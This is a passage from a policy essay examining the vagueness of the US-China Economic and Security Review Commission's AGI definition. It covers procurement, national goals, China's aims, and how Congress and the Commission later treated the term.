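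An agency can also pay in stages. It might release one payment when a system learns an unfamiliar piece of software from the manual, and another when the system can still use the software a month later without help. Each stage has its own acceptance test, and the agency can stop after any stage. Many of the tests could come from operational definitions like those of Hendrycks and colleagues or Burnell and colleagues.

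"Other transaction" agreements give officials still more freedom. These are binding deals that fall outside most of the FAR, and Congress lets the Defense Department use them for research and prototypes. The two sides can negotiate nearly everything, including who owns the results, and can revise the goals as they learn more. In June 2025, without needing a definition of AGI, the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI for prototypes of advanced AI for military and administrative use.

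These methods answer most of the procurement objection. The objection is weakest on ending payment, because the government can also cancel most contracts for its own convenience and negotiate a settlement. For the other three needs, officials can write a description, a test and a scoring rule for each stage.

Officials would still have to choose the stages, and the vague definition would cost money from the first year. If the goal is to match the median adult in every domain, officials should spend most on what AI does worst, such as learning from experience and remembering it. If the goal is to surpass the sharpest minds, they also have to pay for better performance in fields where AI already beats most people. Under either plan, every contract could be sound and contractors could meet every milestone, and officials could still disagree about whether the United States had acquired AGI.

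## Whether it could serve as a national goal

A national goal can be less precise than a contract. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, nobody could say exactly what would end the "war on cancer", and Congress has paid for cancer research ever since. That goal works because people agree on what counts as progress, such as fewer deaths. President Kennedy set a much more precise goal for the Apollo program, which was to land a man on the moon and bring him home safely before the end of the 1960s.

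It would be unfair to hold the Commission's one sentence to Kennedy's standard. But the Commission proposed a race, so its goal should at least help officials choose between research projects and tell whether the United States is ahead.

### The effect on research and debate

"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research", a 2025 paper by researchers from industry, policy and academia, describes six "traps" that come from making AGI the aim. Salvaggio (2025), one of its co-authors, gave policymakers his own account of the traps in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, an article for Tech Policy Press. He does not mention the Commission, and the paper is about the goals of AI research in general, so applying the argument to the Commission's program takes an extra step.

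Three of the traps depend on AGI being vague. Salvaggio calls one of them the illusion of consensus and illustrates it with a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They began by describing AGI as a system that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better. After several changes, they ended up describing it as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that this description would cover calculators and automated telephone switchboards. Company leaders disagree as widely about what AGI is. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested it is any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

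Another trap is bad science. If nobody has said what AGI is or how to measure it, researchers can present almost any result as a step towards it. Under the Commission's definition, program managers could report a new mathematical proof as progress towards surpassing the sharpest minds, and a better memory as progress towards matching ordinary people. Both reports would be true, and it is hard to think of a result they would have to report as a failure.

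The last of the three is "generality debt", which means putting off hard decisions in the hope that AGI will make them easier. Salvaggio's example is people who accept AI's growing use of energy because they expect AGI to solve the climate crisis.

The other three traps are objections to the goal itself, so the Commission could not have answered them even with a definition everyone accepted. Salvaggio argues that those pursuing AGI pass off political choices as technical ones, that money and luck determine which goals researchers adopt, and that most of the public has no say.

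Salvaggio shows that talk about AGI is confused, but he offers less evidence that the confusion has held research back. OpenAI has pursued a loosely defined AGI for years and has still produced exact results, such as its November 2026 proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Its researchers could work on well-defined problems that mathematicians had already set. A government program could do the same, though its managers would have to find those problems outside the Commission's definition.

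Researchers' preferences also count against making AGI a national goal. In the survey of AI researchers that the AI Now Institute cited, 77% would prioritize designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

### Whether China is in the same race

Helberg's reason for the program was that China "is racing towards AGI". Lovely replied in Obsolete that the Commission would presumably have put any solid evidence for this in its report, though he did not claim that China was not racing. He looked at what the Chinese government had said, starting with its 2017 AI development plan, the source of the often-quoted aim to lead the world in AI by 2030.

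The plan aims for China's AI industry to reach 1 trillion yuan in that year. Lovely put this at about $190 billion in today's money, slightly more than forecasters expected China's AI market to reach by 2030 and less than they expected for the American market. He concluded that the plan's ambitions were ordinary for industrial growth, since some forecasters think AGI would more than double income per person every year.

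Other readers have taken the same document as evidence of a race. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, states that the two countries are "openly competing" for leadership in AGI. It cites the 2017 plan and the aim of leading in AI by 2030 as evidence of China's national ambition. But leading in AI is the same goal as building AGI only if AGI means something like "the best AI".

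Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The comparison may understate the weakness of the Commission's position, because an "AGI gap" would be harder to disprove. Analysts could count missiles, but they would have to agree on what to count before they could measure a lead in AGI.

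The Commission's staff have since described China's aims differently from Helberg. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a staff paper published in March, repeats the 2024 report's definition of AGI and compares it with "general AI", her English label for the Chinese term 通用人工智能. She explains that AGI is about rivaling human cognition, whereas general AI is about developmental goals such as higher manufacturing productivity, with models tailored to particular industries. In her account, China expects to lead by deploying AI everywhere and improving it through use, not through "a single breakthrough model".

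Luong wrote that the Commission's report "defined" AGI this way, which is more accurate than the Commission's own "generally defined".

Spending estimates fit Luong's account. She cites estimates that four American technology companies made at least $350 billion in capital investments in AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. Another estimate for China was $98 billion. But American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, and Luong leaves open whether China prefers its approach or adopted it out of necessity.

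There is good evidence on the other side, most of it from companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said AGI was only a starting point and the final goal was a superintelligence that surpasses humans, which is close to the Commission's superiority clause. SCSP also names the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence as national programs that openly seek AGI.

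The evidence about officials is harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, which leads the Chinese Communist Party, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", which would mean China's top leaders had spoken in favor of AGI. According to Luong's footnote, the term in Chinese documents refers to broadly capable AI and is not equated with human intelligence, though she adds that such systems may be comparable to people "in some or all domains". So a Chinese program for general AI could produce AGI even if no one set out to match humans.

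Chinese experts do discuss AI that surpasses humans. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warning that a future superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. His warning is not evidence that the Chinese government wants to build one.

Helberg's claim therefore seems right about some Chinese companies and unproven about the Chinese state. It would have been easier to judge if he had said which kind of AGI he meant.

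### Why a race needs a finish line

Suppose that in 2030 an American system beats the best human experts in every field that examiners test, while Chinese systems run most of the world's factories. The United States would have won by the Commission's definition, but China would have won by the aims Luong describes. Either government could declare victory, or decide that it was losing and needed to spend more.

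Some American analysts think this is roughly what is happening. In written testimony for a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing "along other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of government policy.

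Rivals can compete without a fixed end point, as companies do for market share. The Commission also wrote of "U.S. AGI leadership", which sounds more like a position to hold than a point to reach. Officials could track leadership by comparing the two countries' best models on the same tests. Luong does this and finds American models narrowly ahead. On this view, the aim is simply to have better AI than China, so neither the definition of AGI nor the term itself matters much.

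Kuiken's argument needs a more precise definition of AGI. He told Axios that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover", but whether a country is first, and how much it gains from being first, depend on what counts as AGI. A system that matched the median adult in every domain might be very useful without giving its owner a lasting lead. One that surpassed the best researchers could perhaps extend the lead by itself.

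Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked "What does winning look like?" in a comment that Lovely reprinted. He supposed that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China, which then starts a crash program, and asked what the Americans would do with their lead. They could sabotage the Chinese program, sell China a license or just enjoy faster growth, but he doubted that supporters of a race had chosen any of these. A better definition of AGI would not answer his question, since even a goal as clear as Kennedy's left open what Americans should do after they landed on the moon.

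### The "North Star" defense

Kuiken called the AGI program a "strategic North Star project". He probably did not mean this as a reply to critics of the definition, but it suggests the best reply available. Sailors steer by the North Star without expecting to reach it, and a goal can likewise give direction even if nobody can say when it has been met.

The defense works for anything the program would need under every reading of the definition. More electricity, chips and researchers would help a team trying to match the median adult as well as one trying to surpass the sharpest minds. The defense is weaker once officials have to choose between improving AI's weaknesses and extending its strengths. It also fits poorly with the Commission's wording, which was about "acquiring" AGI and not just heading towards it.

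Kuiken mainly argued that China might surprise the United States. At an event in May 2025, reported by The Washington Times (2025), he said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain", and that Americans should always assume so. DeepSeek had given him a good example that January, with a model that came close to the best American ones despite the export controls.

A government that waits for proof of a secret program may wait too long. The Soviet Union ran a secret program to land cosmonauts on the moon and denied it for about 20 years. But if Americans always assume that China is hiding something better, no evidence could ever show them that they are ahead. Helberg had stated his claim about AGI as a fact. The Commission was more open about this a year later, when it wrote about quantum computers that could break encryption. It stated that "for the purposes of this recommendation"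 it "presumes" China is racing to build them and is probably hiding its best work, so readers can see that this is an assumption and decide whether to accept it.

The Commission has also argued against waiting for perfect requirements when developing drones. Its *2025 Report to Congress* proposed a drone factory that would put new systems into use within 12 to 24 months and improve them through feedback, instead of holding back "in pursuit of flawless specifications". The same approach could suit AI, which companies already improve by releasing successive versions. But soldiers can give useful feedback on a drone, such as whether it flies far enough, because they know what they want it to do.

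In a January 2025 memo, SCSP proposed a version of the plan better suited to a vague goal. It called for several "moonshot" programs at once, arguing that the country could run more than one because AGI is not purely a matter of hardware. Each program could then have its own target. SCSP also relied on *Levels of AGI*, the Google DeepMind scale that runs from "emerging" to "superhuman", and noted that "virtuoso" AGI had not yet arrived. It could have used this scale to specify which level the moonshots should reach, but it asked only for "AGI platforms and applications" for national security.

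The Commission could have named a level of AGI without delaying the work, so urgency does not explain why it left this out, though urgency is a good reason to start before every detail is settled. If anything, a country in a hurry needs more to know what to build first. After the first moon landing, people could tell who had won without having to settle what counted as a moon landing, even though the Soviet program was still secret.

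### How Congress has handled the term

In May 2024, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, the four senators who led a bipartisan working group on AI, warned that there was no widespread agreement on what AGI is or on the threshold for achieving it. Wasil and Durgin quote their advice that the relevant committees should "better define AGI in consultation with experts", estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and only then develop a policy. Six months later, the Commission told Congress how AGI "is generally defined" and moved directly to recommending a policy.

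Some senators tried to define AGI in a 2025 bill, S.2604, which would have had the secretary of defense set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. According to ModernAction's *S.2604*, a summary of the bill, its definition covers AI systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. "Most" is far weaker than the Commission's "all" and "every". "Potential" is weaker still, because a system might qualify before it had matched anyone. A broad definition makes sense for a committee meant to look ahead, but it would make a poor national goal, since supporters could argue that the systems of 2025 already met it.

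The version that became law on December 18, 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), does not define AGI. This section of the annual defense act has the same co-chairs and deadlines as S.2604, so lawmakers seem to have based it on that bill. They removed "general" from the committee's name but used "artificial general intelligence" four times in its duties. They defined only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* had to borrow a definition from IBM to explain the provision.

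The omission does little harm here. Section 1535 orders a study, not a race, and the committee's main duty is to plan for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. Its members can do that without deciding where AGI begins. They must also set "measurable goals" to guide the Pentagon's spending, a requirement the Commission did not set for its own program. Their report is due by January 31, 2027, and its unclassified part will be public.

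It is unclear how much work the committee has done. The defense secretary had to set it up by April 1, 2026, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30 that he had done so or that it had met. No later report of a meeting seems to have appeared. The Pentagon does not have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so it may be meeting in private. Senator Jim Banks asked the secretary in a March letter for a briefing on the plans. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due.

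A definition would matter more in a law that created the Commission's program. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) argues that Congress now has to get such definitions right in the text of a law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' usual practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The paper's argument somewhat overstates the problem, because Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. But if lawmakers copied the Commission's sentence into a law and added nothing more, a judge might have to decide what "all cognitive domains" means.

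### What the Commission has said since

The Commission has not publicly improved the definition, and it now emphasizes the goal less. None of the ten key recommendations in its 2025 report openly renews the call for an AGI program, though one, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified and could conceivably renew it.

The same report shows that the Commission can write a clearer goal. It asked Congress to adopt the goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, seeking a "quantum computational advantage" in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. That goal has a date and names three fields, though the Commission did not say how large an advantage would count. Another recommendation, to "unlock biology as a general-purpose technology" by the end of the decade, has a date but is otherwise about as vague as the one on AGI.

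In June 2026 the Commission published its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide to technical terms for Congress and the public. The chair, Randall Schriver, called clear, common language "the foundation for sound policy" in the announcement, *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026). Kuiken, by then vice chair, added that "getting the language right keeps good policy on pace". The glossary has entries for "AI slop" and server racks but none for AGI. The term appears once, under "Embodied AI", where the Commission notes that Chinese scientists see robots and other physical machines as a possible path to it. The October version adds many entries, including "compute" and "scaling laws", but still none for AGI.

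The glossary defines "AI ecosystem", the phrase the Commission used when it asked for a DX rating. The definition covers "all elements" involved in developing, deploying and using AI, including talent, governance and funding, which is too broad to help decide which orders a supplier should fill first.

The glossary may omit AGI because it is mostly about chips, models and data, which the Commission now also discusses most. In August 2026 Kuiken told Reuters that Congress should draw up a national data strategy and that this was the Commission's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. He was discussing a paper on data, so he may have meant only the most important recommendation on that subject.

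The Commission published its latest report on November 18, 2026, with 30 recommendations, including ten key ones. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists the report's main concerns as AI, chips and data security. The topics listed on the web page for the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include "the AI tech stack" and China's use of data but not AGI. The 30 recommendations may still include a renewed call for the program, but AGI is less prominent than it was in 2024. The Commission does not appear to have announced that the United States has acquired AGI or that it has given up the goal.
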